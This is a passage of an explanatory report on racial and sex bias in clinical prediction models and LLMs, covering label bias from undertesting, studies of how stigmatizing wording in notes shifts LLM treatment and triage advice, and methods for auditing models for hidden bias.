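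In an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer said more broadly that careless use of past records will "teach algorithms bad lessons". Obermeyer returned to the subject in June 2026 in a KFF podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, about how far the industry had come since the audit. Runquist (2026) is fairly pessimistic about that progress in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, arguing that health systems are adopting AI faster than they build the oversight needed to detect unequal results, while the US government narrows its requirements.

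The audit's numbers do not apply to models that use notes, because few of those models predict total spending, and the gap could be larger, smaller or absent at a different hospital or for a different outcome. But the main lesson holds for any kind of input. Leaving out race did not protect patients, because the algorithm was trained to predict an outcome that measured need differently in the two groups. Replacing the claims with redacted notes would not have fixed this. Calibration would have looked just as reassuring, because it compares a model's predictions with the label the model was trained to predict.

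### When untested patients count as healthy

A recorded diagnosis can be a biased label if doctors test some groups more than others, even though it seems much safer than using cost as a stand-in for need.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how outcomes come to be recorded unequally. If a doctor doesn't order a test, the record has no result, and developers usually count the patient as healthy. Many models for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, use a definition based on laboratory tests, which an untested patient cannot meet. Developers count untested patients as healthy instead of excluding them because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small share of people whom doctors already suspect of being ill.

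Disparate censorship is label bias that arises when groups are tested at different rates and untested patients are counted as healthy. "Censorship" here is a statistical term for a value that nobody observed.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients in both group A and group B. Doctors test 80% of group A patients who have it and 50% of group B patients who have it, and the test is always right.

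| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Cases in the record | 80 | 50 |
| Cases counted as healthy | 20 | 50 |
| Average score if the notes fully reveal the group | 8% | 5% |
| Average score if the notes give no clue to the group | 6.5% | 6.5% |

A model that can infer a patient's group from the text will predict an average risk of 8% for group A and 5% for group B. Both figures match the record, so the model looks perfectly calibrated in each group. But the true risk is 10% in both groups, so the model underestimates it by 2 percentage points in group A and 5 in group B, and predicts a difference between the groups that does not exist.

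Real notes fall between the last two rows of the table. If nothing else in the notes predicts the disease, the earlier formula for an old treatment gap also applies, with the false 3-point difference in place of *d*. If the notes were as revealing as those in Boston, where R² was about one third, the average scores would be about 7% and 6%.

The model that cannot tell the groups apart is the fairest of these because it correctly gives both groups the same average risk. But an auditor who relied on the record would conclude that the model overestimates risk in group B, where it predicts 6.5% and the record shows 5%. Lowering group B's scores to match the record would move them further from the true risk of 10%.

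Even a perfect model would fail such an audit. If it flagged exactly the 100 sick patients in each group, the record would show 20 false alarms in group A and 50 in group B. A hospital might then decide the model is unreliable for group B and raise the threshold for an alert, even though the extra alarms were for patients whose illness its doctors had missed.

The error can also grow over time. Suppose the hospital uses the scores to decide whom to test. Group B has lower scores, so doctors test fewer of its patients. The next year they find only 40% of its cases, the recorded rate falls to 4%, and a model retrained on the new record predicts even less disease for the group. Chang and colleagues describe this as a harmful feedback loop.

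### The conditions that matter

Unequal testing does not always make a model perform worse for one group. Chang and colleagues distinguish differences in overall testing rates from undertesting, where doctors test members of one group less often than equally high-risk members of another. Doctors may have good reason to test one group more if its members are older and sicker. Equal testing rates can also hide undertesting if one group is at higher risk and should be tested more.

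They measured performance by how well a model ranks patients, and compared the groups in two ways. The first was the difference between the groups' AUCs. The second compared the chance that a sick patient from group A ranks above a healthy patient from group B with the chance that a sick patient from group B ranks above a healthy patient from group A.

If the two groups have the same range of features, and the same features mean the same risk, undertesting creates no gap in either measure (the bottom row of the table above). The model cannot distinguish the groups, so it treats them alike. It still underestimates everyone's risk, and the undertested group still has more missed diagnoses, but the model adds no further difference.

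One group may have more of the features that cause disease, even though any given set of features carries the same risk in both groups. If doctors undertest this higher-risk group and miss cases, a gap can arise between the groups. Undertesting the lower-risk group does much less damage, because that group has fewer cases to miss and the model can still learn which features matter from the properly tested higher-risk group.

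Chang and colleagues checked this with simulated patients, each with ten features that would in principle let a model rank the patients perfectly. They gradually raised the level of risk at which simulated doctors tested one of the groups, trained a model on the resulting record, and compared its rankings with the truth. When the doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the gaps grew steadily. When the doctors undertested the lower-risk group, the difference in AUC never exceeded 0.01, even as the share of missed cases in that group approached 100%.

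That last result also shows why ranking measures are not enough. Omitting nearly every case in a group from the record seriously harms those patients, yet a model trained on that record can still rank them well while giving all of them scores too low for anyone to act on.

The same features can also indicate different risks in different groups. Women with heart attacks, for instance, may have different symptoms from men. If doctors order tests based on symptoms typical of men, they will miss many high-risk women, whose symptoms will then look harmless in the record. In the simulations, the gaps widened as the two groups' patterns of disease grew more different and as doctors tested one group less.

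Chang and colleagues proved that the gap can disappear in this situation if, within each group, doctors are always more likely to test the patients at higher risk. However, the proof also requires the model to have each patient's group as an input, which an attribute-blind model does not have. The proposal to use race to correct for unevenly recorded family histories rests on a similar idea.

The proofs assume that a patient's features fully determine whether the patient is ill. Real notes never contain that much information, so the proofs' exact conditions are less useful to a hospital than the general warning about undertesting a high-risk group.

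To see whether testing rates differ in practice, the researchers compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. Black patients were significantly less likely to have blood counts, basic blood chemistry, blood cultures, chest X-rays, arterial blood gas tests and a common test for heart failure. The differences for troponin (used to detect heart attacks) and D-dimer (used to look for blood clots) were not significant.

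Chang and colleagues accept that this does not prove undertesting. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, and Black patients may have been younger or had less serious problems. With more than 400,000 admissions, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Still, many developers train models on MIMIC-IV and use these tests to derive labels for conditions such as infection and kidney injury.

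### What notes add to the problem

Clinical notes are the source of many labels as well as the input to the model. Some labels come from billing codes, which coders base on the notes, and others come from software that searches the notes for a disease. Either way, a diagnosis that nobody wrote down counts as absent. If doctors underdiagnose anxiety in Black patients, for example, a model trained to predict recorded anxiety would learn the gap in diagnoses as if it were a real difference in how common anxiety is.

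The same omission can affect both a model's input and the label it is trained to predict. If a nurse does not write down a Black patient's pain, the input contains less evidence of pain, and the label is more likely to show that there was none. A prediction of no pain then matches the label and looks correct, even though the patient was in pain.

Billing codes can depend on treatment as well as on illness. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives an example from sepsis. Albumin, a treatment fluid, costs more than the alternatives, so patients who receive it are more likely to have a code for sepsis. Among patients given a cheaper fluid, only the most severe cases get the code. If a hospital gave albumin more often to one group, that group would seem to have more sepsis than it did.

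The record also shows which tests doctors chose to order, and those choices can themselves help predict a patient's outcome. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, using 272 common laboratory tests to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, having an order at all was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients with an order usually had worse survival, but for 22 tests, including some that doctors typically order at routine checkups, they had better survival.

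The researchers then compared the results of the tests with their timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and whether the patient had already had the same test. For 118 of 174 tests, timing predicted survival better than the result did. A doctor who orders blood tests in the middle of the night is usually worried about the patient. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one.

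Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that among 10,000 patients who had anesthesia in New York, severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones. So the amount of data on a patient reflects both how ill the patient was and how much attention the patient got.

Notes often reveal a doctor's suspicion before any result comes back, as in "Concern for sepsis, cultures sent." These signs help a model make predictions, and Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers can learn from such patterns if they model them explicitly. But if doctors are slower to suspect a disease in one group, that group's notes will contain fewer signs of suspicion, and the model will give patients in that group lower scores.

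This can happen even when the model has no clue to race. If 40% of the invented hospital's tests come back positive in both groups, its doctors must have tested 200 patients to record 80 cases in group A, and 125 to record 50 in group B. In this example, the model is given only one fact from the notes, whether a doctor ordered the test.

The model will predict a risk of 40% for patients with a test order and zero for everyone else, because the record never shows an untested patient as positive. Its average scores are again 8% for group A and 5% for group B. But 2.5% of untested patients in group A (20 of 800) and 5.7% in group B (50 of 875) have the disease. The model gives all of them a risk of zero, so it misses more sick people in group B.

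The earlier test for proxies would not detect this. If the developers added each patient's group to the model, the weight on the test order would stay the same, because patients with an order have a 40% chance of a recorded case in either group. By that standard, the order is an ordinary medical predictor and the error is entirely in the label. Restricting the model to notes written before the test would help, though a doctor may write down a suspicion well before ordering one.

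Outcomes that leave little room for opinion are safer to predict than a diagnosis, but their records still have gaps. NYUTron's readmission label covered only NYU's own records, so a patient who was readmitted to a different hospital counted as not readmitted. If patients in one group are more often readmitted elsewhere, the model will underestimate that group's risk.

Death in the hospital is probably the most reliable label, but deaths after discharge are harder to count. The hospitals in Agniel and colleagues' study identified deaths mainly by matching patients' details to a government file, so missing or incorrect details could cause errors. If clerks misspell some groups' names more often, more of those groups' deaths will be missing from the record.

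### Later audits and reviews

The evidence on whether health care algorithms disadvantage Black patients is more mixed than the cost algorithm alone might suggest. In *The Impact of Health Care Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, Siddique, Tipton and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed studies published between 2011 and September 2023 and concluded that algorithms can reduce, perpetuate or worsen disparities, whether or not they explicitly use race.

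The review included 63 studies, according to a summary in HCN's *Algorithms at the Intersection of Technology and Equity in Healthcare*. Of these, 51 were modeling studies, which typically estimate what an algorithm would do rather than observe its effect on care. Five compared results before and after a change, and only one was a randomized trial. Siddique and colleagues caution that the findings may depend heavily on the setting. The review included too few studies of algorithms in use to show how often deployed tools are biased or in which direction.

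A related report for a US government agency found that some algorithms reduced disparities. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Impact of healthcare algorithms on racial and ethnic disparities* (2023), this happened when developers included race to address a known disparity, for example in allocating kidney transplants. The cost algorithm shows that changing the label can also reduce bias without adding race, so whether an algorithm includes race does not by itself determine whether it is biased.

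Some models perform better for a disadvantaged group. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* tested several models that predict which children will develop obesity. The models did slightly better for African American children and those on Medicaid than for all children together, which the researchers had not expected. These were research models rather than tools in use at a hospital. The comparison relied on recorded outcomes, as most such comparisons must, so it could not show whether the records missed more cases in one group.

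A hospital's own check for bias can miss label bias if it only compares predictions with recorded outcomes. The cost algorithm would have passed such a check. Obermeyer and colleagues found its bias because they had a second measure of need that did not come from the label. For many diagnoses, a hospital has no such measure unless it tests a sample of patients whom its doctors would not have tested.

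Runquist also notes that the evidence is concentrated on bias against Black patients, with gaps for other groups. For example, label bias could be just as common among patients who speak little English, because a doctor who cannot take a full history may not know which test to order.

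## How the wording of a note changes a language model's advice

Label bias enters a model through training on a hospital's own records. A hospital can use a general LLM without training it on those records, so it might hope that the LLM will judge each note on the clinical facts alone. That will happen only if the note is free of the writer's attitude to the patient, as the third premise assumes, or if that attitude doesn't affect the LLM's answer.

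Goddu and colleagues found that residents treated pain less aggressively after reading a note with stigmatizing wording. Several teams have since run counterfactual tests on LLMs, changing the wording of a case while keeping the clinical facts fixed as far as they could.

### Up to 21 phrases in four notes

*Artificial Intolerance* tested nine LLMs from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, knee pain in a patient with obesity, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain but does not show up on scans or blood tests. The researchers then swapped in up to 21 stigmatizing phrases, seven each of doubt, blame and maligning. Some versions drew 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 phrases from all three types, and others used 1, 4 or 7 phrases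 of a single type.

Each version had 128 variants with different names, ages, genders and races. The sickle cell patients were all Black, so those variants changed sexual orientation instead of race. With 15 versions of each note, every model answered 1,920 queries per condition. For each query, the model had to choose one of four actions. For the knee, the options were to continue the current plan, order an MRI scan, refer the patient to an orthopedic surgeon, or order the scan and make the referral. The least intensive action scored 0, the two in the middle 50 each, and the most intensive 100.

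All nine models shifted toward less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single phrase produced a statistically significant shift, and the shift grew as the researchers added more phrases. Phrases expressing doubt lowered the treatment scores most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia and smallest for sickle cell disease, perhaps because the evidence for fibromyalgia comes almost entirely from the patient's own account. Qwen and DeepSeek shifted the most and GLM the least.

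The wording also had a much larger effect than the patient's stated race, gender, age or name. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a heavily stigmatized note differs from the neutral one in up to 21 places, while a new identity changes only a few words. Each set of 128 variants also comes from a single note, so the study shows that the effect is stable for four invented notes, but not how common it would be in a hospital's real notes.

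The researchers ran the main tests with the models' reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. When they increased reasoning in the most affected model for each condition, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Asking the model to rewrite the note in neutral language before giving advice was less effective than increasing reasoning.

### Does a lower score mean worse care?

The scoring treats more intensive care as better, which is questionable in at least two of the four cases. In the sickle cell case, the top score goes to 4 mg of intravenous hydromorphone, a strong opioid. According to the last entry in the note, the patient is asleep but easy to wake, and is not keeping his oxygen mask on. Opioids can slow breathing, so a careful doctor might start with less. But the patient takes large doses of opioids every day, so a small dose might do little for him.

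In the knee case, the top score goes to offering both the scan and the referral the patient asked for. The researchers say that a high score can mean care that responds to the patient's preferences, but a doctor who declines a scan that is unlikely to help is not treating the patient badly.

LLMs may also recommend too much care to begin with. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, LLMs recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. If LLMs do recommend too much care, a stigmatizing phrase that makes a model recommend less could bring its advice closer to a physician's.

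These objections are about what the shift means for patients, not whether it happened. Two notes with the same facts should lead to the same advice, whichever of the two answers is better. However, some of the paired notes differ in their facts, as in Goddu and colleagues' experiment. The researchers kept vital signs and laboratory results identical, but other details changed along with the tone.

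| Condition | Neutral note | Stigmatizing note | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | How often it happens |
| Knee pain | "Range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | "Poor effort with range of motion testing" | A finding from the examination |
| Cirrhosis | "has questions about the hepatitis A and B vaccines" | "is skeptical of the hepatitis A and B vaccines" | The patient's view of the vaccines |
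| Fibromyalgia | "eager to try pregabalin" so that he can exercise | "refuses to try an exercise program" without a drug for the pain | Willingness to follow the plan |

Most of the doubting phrases are a cleaner test of tone, because they change only how the writer presents a statement. For example, the man with knee pain "claims that his symptoms have not improved", where the writer of the neutral note states this as fact. Since doubt also had the largest effect on treatment, tone probably affects the model's advice even when the facts stay the same.

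The word "claims" can carry information, though. In the neutral cirrhosis note, the man has not drunk alcohol for 18 months, while in the stigmatizing one he "claims" this. Recent drinking is highly relevant to one of the decisions, whether to refer him for a liver transplant. Because the doctor who wrote the note met the patient, giving some weight to the doctor's suspicion would be sensible if such suspicions were usually right. Nobody has shown that they are, and if doctors doubt some groups more than others without good reason, the model will pass on that unfairness.

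The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire designed for clinicians, with questions such as how much they liked the patient. Scores fell sharply for every model and condition, even where the treatment advice held steady. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's underlying representation of the patient has deteriorated. But some of the fall comes from the model using relevant information in the note, because one question is how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and the word "noncompliant" is evidence about that.

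### Emergency patients whose outcome was known

Jarrett, an emergency physician at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, led a study of how three open-source LLMs prioritize patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the method. Using emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess, the team paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked the models which of the two should get priority. The outcome determined the right answer, so no one had to decide which care was best. With neutral records, all three models picked the patient who later deteriorated at a rate well above chance.

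The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate and checked whether the model now prioritized the other patient. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department moved priority to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and it did some harm in every model and dataset. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies moved priority away from the patient in up to 9.5% of comparisons. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

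These percentages are the worst results for each detail, and the models differed a lot. Jarrett advises hospitals to test each tool against real patient outcomes before using it.

Because the researchers knew who had deteriorated, every such switch was a mistake for that patient. But a model may still be right to use the detail. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, a model that ranked them slightly lower would be right more often than wrong. A test that adds the label only to patients who deteriorated would count only the model's errors. To find out whether the label helps or hurts overall, researchers would have to test the model on patients who really were frequent visitors, including the many who did not deteriorate.

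The team also compared neutral and stigmatizing versions of the same kind of detail. Alexander reports that the stigmatizing version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Here too, the versions differed in facts as well as tone. One neutral version was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", and its counterpart was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". In this case the different facts make the result look worse for the models, because someone who injected heroin today is at risk of an overdose or a serious infection. It is hard to see a medical reason for moving that patient down the queue.

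### Referral letters and patients' own messages

Specialists decide whom to see first partly from another doctor's referral letter, which often includes an opinion about the patient. In *AI-Assisted Rheumatology Triage Changes With Referral Framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) tested five LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 30 invented cases that physicians had written, each in three phrasings. They made 57 kinds of change to the cases and ran more than 200,000 queries. They had expected details about the patient's social background to distort the answers most.

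The largest shifts came from how the letters described the case. When a letter called the patient anxious, the models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes 13.1% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the original letter. At that rate, a clinic might mistake joint disease for stress in about nine more patients in every hundred. A dismissive remark from the referring doctor also made the models rate cases as less urgent. Race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status and a language barrier had no detectable effect.

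A small increase might be reasonable for anxiety, which is a medical fact as well as a description and can cause real symptoms. But an anxious patient may still have a rheumatic disease, which can be painful and frightening. The dismissive remark is the cleaner test because it adds one doctor's opinion but no new finding.

Some changes in wording affect an LLM's advice even though they express no one's opinion. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 61 invented messages from cancer patients and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit, all describing patients' symptoms. They left out conditions specific to one sex. Four LLMs then advised whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed further resources such as a test. The table shows some results for the first question, averaged over the models and both sets of messages.

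| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Models reduced care |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful, dramatic language | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Hesitant language | 9.8% | 3.0% |
| Patient's sex swapped | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Typing errors | 7.0% | 1.0% (not significant) |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Extra spaces | 6.4% | 3.6% |

The researchers had a small LLM, Llama 3 8B, write the colorful and hesitant versions. The colorful ones were longer than the originals (132 words on average instead of 115 for the cancer messages), so the rewriting may have exaggerated symptoms or added details. The changes in the last three rows avoid this problem because a simple program made them. Extra spaces carry no information about a patient's health, yet they changed the advice in about one case in 16.

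After the researchers inserted the extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Messy formatting can therefore hurt one group more even when it is equally common in both. The four models, which include GPT-4, are now very old, and current ones may handle stray spaces better. The study also used patients' messages rather than clinical notes, though notes contain plenty of typing errors and odd formatting too.

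People also respond to such changes, but they seem to be less sensitive to them than LLMs are. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared clinicians' and LLMs' answers to the same three questions. When the patient's gender or the style of the text changed but the clinical content did not, the LLMs changed their recommendations more than the clinicians did.

### When stated race or sex does change the advice

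The studies by Jarrett and Omar and *Artificial Intolerance* together suggest that stating a patient's race has little effect on an LLM, but other studies have found large effects. In 2025 Omar led a test that collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic labels. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients labeled as having high incomes than for those labeled as having low or middle incomes.

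Stating the patient's sex can change the advice even more. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to three recent LLMs, 30 times for each combination of age and sex. At the younger ages tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room for 96.7% of men and 6.7% of women. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference disappeared at age 65.

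The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For the men, they still listed a brain tumor as a possible cause. Doctors routinely use sex to judge which disease is more likely, but the models rated the symptoms as similarly severe in both sexes, and missing a tumor is dangerous even when another diagnosis is more likely. Wong used only one set of symptoms, so the result shows how large the effect can be but not how often it occurs.

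By contrast, the most thorough recent audit found almost no racial or sex bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, collected 58,080 answers in November 2026 from 17 models, some at several settings. The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and made decisions about opioids in six cases the researchers had drafted with an LLM and 50 from an existing collection. The researchers varied the patient's race or ethnicity (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name.

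The researchers compared each identity with a white man in the same case, in 1,386 comparisons. No difference was significant after they corrected for the total number of tests. In the collection of 50 cases, no identity's average pain rating differed from the white man's by more than 0.17 points. When the researchers corrected only for the tests within each model, six differences were significant, and in all six the Black patient got a higher pain rating or more offers of opioids.

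The evidence on opioids is weaker than the evidence on pain ratings. The first part of the audit had only six cases, too few to rule out differences of around 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. The prompts were also short and asked for brief answers in a fixed format, so the audit provides little evidence about a model that works through a long record.

Such a test can easily mislead. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. The researchers had used two names for white men, and nearly all of the difference came from one of them, Greg Baker. If they had used only that name, they might have reported a bias against white men.

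### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. Young and Matthews point out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain differently depending on the patient's race and gender, while a later test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases found no such effect. They suggest that companies have since trained the most direct forms of this bias out of their models. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the models in Wong's test were recent too. Models also give different advice for the same patients. For white men in the 50 cases, one model recommended the higher opioid dose 6% of the time and another 93%.

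The task also affects how much a patient's race or sex can change a model's advice. A broken thigh bone is painful for any patient, so race and sex are of little use in rating the pain. They can have more influence when a headache has several possible causes, because the patient's sex does change the odds of each. They can have even more influence on whether a model recommends a mental health assessment, since almost any patient could have one.

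The studies also define bias differently. Omar's 2025 test counted any difference between groups, including more urgent care for Black patients. Jarrett's team counted only harmful switches, in which a patient who was about to deteriorate lost priority. If the word "Black" makes a model treat a case as slightly more urgent, that counts as bias in Omar's test but not in Jarrett's. The two findings on race are therefore compatible, and the small differences in the pain audit point in the same direction. None of these three studies found that LLMs withhold care from patients because the record says they are Black. But more care is not always better, because an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure someone and a needless mental health referral can be insulting.

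Flip rates also differ from averages. The flip rate is the share of cases in which changing a detail changes the answer. Suppose swapping the patient's sex in 100 cases makes a model rate ten as more urgent and ten as less urgent. The flip rate is 20%, but the average difference between men and women is zero. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier study by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. Those figures alone do not show which sex did worse.

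Flip rates also include random variation. When Young and Matthews gave Gemma 3 identical cases twice, its decision on strong opioids changed 17.9% of the time. That rose only to 19.3% when they also changed the patient's identity, so nearly all the apparent sensitivity to identity was noise. They also cite a study of clinical LLM agents in which repeated runs disagreed between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. By that standard, a flip rate of 9.9% could be noise, but one of 43.8% almost certainly is not.

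Sample size, by contrast, made Omar's 2025 test more likely to detect a small difference. It had more than 50,000 answers for each label, enough to make a difference of one percentage point statistically significant if the answers were independent. The pain audit had 150 answers for each identity in the 50 cases, for each combination of model setting and way of signaling identity, so it could easily miss a gap of that size.

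In Zhang's test, details such as insurance and housing shifted urgency ratings. This may differ from Jarrett's finding on insurance because Zhang used an older, smaller model and measured changes in the average rating in either direction, and a rating can move a little without changing which of two patients goes first.

The results on wording are more consistent than those on race, although the studies used different models, tasks and measures. If a hospital redacts its notes before giving them to an LLM, it deletes the stated race, which had mostly small or inconsistent effects in these tests, but leaves wording such as "claims", "anxious" and "frequent visitor".

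### From a wording effect to a gap between groups

Like Goddu and colleagues' experiment, these tests measure how the wording affects a patient whose note contains it. They do not measure a gap between racial groups, which the wording would cause only if it were also more common or more harmful in one group's notes.

If the wording does the same harm in both groups, the gap is simple to calculate:

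gap between groups = effect of the wording × difference in how often it appears

Take the frequent-visitor label's worst result, 9.4%, and suppose the label appears in the notes of 12% of patients in group A and 8% in group B (both shares are invented). The table covers only patients who are about to deteriorate and whom the model compares with someone who looks equally ill, because those are the patients Jarrett's team studied.

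| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients about to deteriorate | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the label | 120 | 80 |
| Patients who lose priority because of it | about 11 | about 8 |
| Share of the whole group | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The gap is 9.4% of 4 percentage points, or about 0.4 points, which is roughly four extra patients in every 1,000. An audit that compared the two groups' average priority would probably miss it. Real differences in wording would give similar or smaller gaps. Sun and colleagues' figure of 5.6 extra negative notes per 100 Black patients would give a gap of about 0.5 points if each note belonged to a different patient and did as much harm as this label. Beach and colleagues' much narrower measure would give about 0.04.

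The average does not show that the whole risk falls on patients with the label, who have a 9.4% chance of losing priority whichever group they belong to. The label also stays in the record, so they face the same risk again at the next emergency. If the label were equally common in both groups, the racial gap would be zero, and a hospital that checked only for differences by race would conclude that nothing was wrong, even though the same share of labeled patients would still lose priority.

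More common wording can produce larger gaps. Suppose that referral letters called 30% of women and 20% of men anxious. Based on the results of Omar and colleagues, the models would attribute symptoms to psychological causes, rightly or wrongly, about 0.9 percentage points more often in women. Markowitz found that clinicians used more emotional language about women, which makes some difference of this kind plausible, though that study covered critical care and not referral letters.

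The formula fails if the same words do more harm to one group. Suppose the label appeared in 10% of notes in both groups but lowered patients' priority 9.4% of the time in group A and 5% in group B. The gap would again be about 0.4 points. Researchers have to vary race and wording together to find such an effect, and check whether the phrase lowers priority more in a Black patient's note than in a white patient's. *Artificial Intolerance* varied both, but its main comparison treats them as separate influences.

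## Tests for hidden bias and what each can show

A hospital can test a model for bias in five main ways. Each test measures something different, so a model can pass one and fail another.

### Try to recover the attribute

An auditor redacts notes the same way the developers did and trains a second model to predict race or sex from them, as Adam and colleagues did with nursing notes. The auditor has to measure the second model's AUC on patients who were not in its training data, because a high AUC on training patients could come from memorized notes rather than general signs of race or sex. Accurate predictions on new patients show only that the notes still contain the information, not that the hospital's own model uses it.

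A low AUC may only mean that the test was poor. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) tried to hide patients' sex from a language model as they trained it on notes. They trained a second network to predict sex from the model's internal numbers, and adjusted the model to make those predictions fail. A new classifier, trained on the finished model, could still extract patients' sex, though an auditor who relied on the second network would have concluded that the information was gone.

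Errors in the hospital's record of race can also distort an audit's results. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem* points out that race fields are often missing, outdated or different from how patients identify themselves, and that the gaps are not random. If staff mostly leave the field blank for patients whose notes give few clues to their race, the AUC for the remaining patients will be too high. The same problem affects any test that groups real patients by recorded race.

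### Compare errors and calibration between groups

The auditor calculates error rates and calibration separately for each group to test whether the model predicts the recorded outcome equally well for all groups.

*Hurtful Words* tested models trained on clinical notes for bias. Zhang and colleagues trained SciBERT further on the Boston notes in MIMIC-III and built classifiers on it for 57 tasks. One task was to predict death in the hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of intensive care. The other 56 were to identify 25 conditions, such as pneumonia and shock, and three broader categories, each once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone. The classifiers also received age and standard severity scores. They had no field for race or sex, but the notes could state either.

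The researchers compared recall (the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag). For each group, the table shows how many of the 57 tasks had a statistically significant gap, and on how many of those the group did better. The table compares men with women, and every other group with whichever group differed from it most.

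| Group | Tasks with a gap in recall | Group did better on | Tasks with a gap in specificity | Group did better on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 | 48 | 3 |
| Medicaid patients | 20 | 4 | 30 | 25 |

Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. At the usual 5% significance threshold, testing 57 tasks would produce about three false findings per comparison, and picking the most different group would produce more. Five recall gaps for Black patients are therefore weak evidence on their own. However, Zhang and colleagues report that many of the gaps by ethnicity and insurance remained after they corrected for the number of tests.

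Recall was lower and specificity was higher for Hispanic patients, as happens when a model flags a group less often. The pattern was the opposite for patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. Both measures tended to be worse for Black patients.

The study does not report calibration, which can lead to a different conclusion than error rates do. The scores in the invented example below are perfectly calibrated. In every group, 60% of the patients with a score of 60% have the condition, and 20% of those with a score of 20% do. The model flags anyone who scores above 50%.

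| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 60% | 500 | 200 |
| Patients with a score of 20% | 500 | 800 |
| Patients who have the condition | 400 | 280 |
| Cases the model flags | 300 | 120 |
| Share of cases missed | 25% | 57% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 33% | 11% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet it misses more than twice as large a share of the cases in group B. This happens because fewer people in group B are at high risk, so a larger share of its cases occur among patients who look healthy. The same effect could partly explain the gaps for Hispanic and Medicare patients, since Medicare patients are older and have higher rates of most of the conditions tested.

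Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that where groups differ in health, the best possible model will usually have unequal error rates. A gap in error rates therefore does not prove that the model is unfair. They suggest adding comparisons that adjust for differences between the groups' patients. In the example, such a comparison would show no gap among patients with the same score.

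A calibration gap is harder to explain away. It can arise in a model that is not given race or sex when the same note indicates different risks in different groups, because the model has to give both groups the same score, which falls between their true risks.

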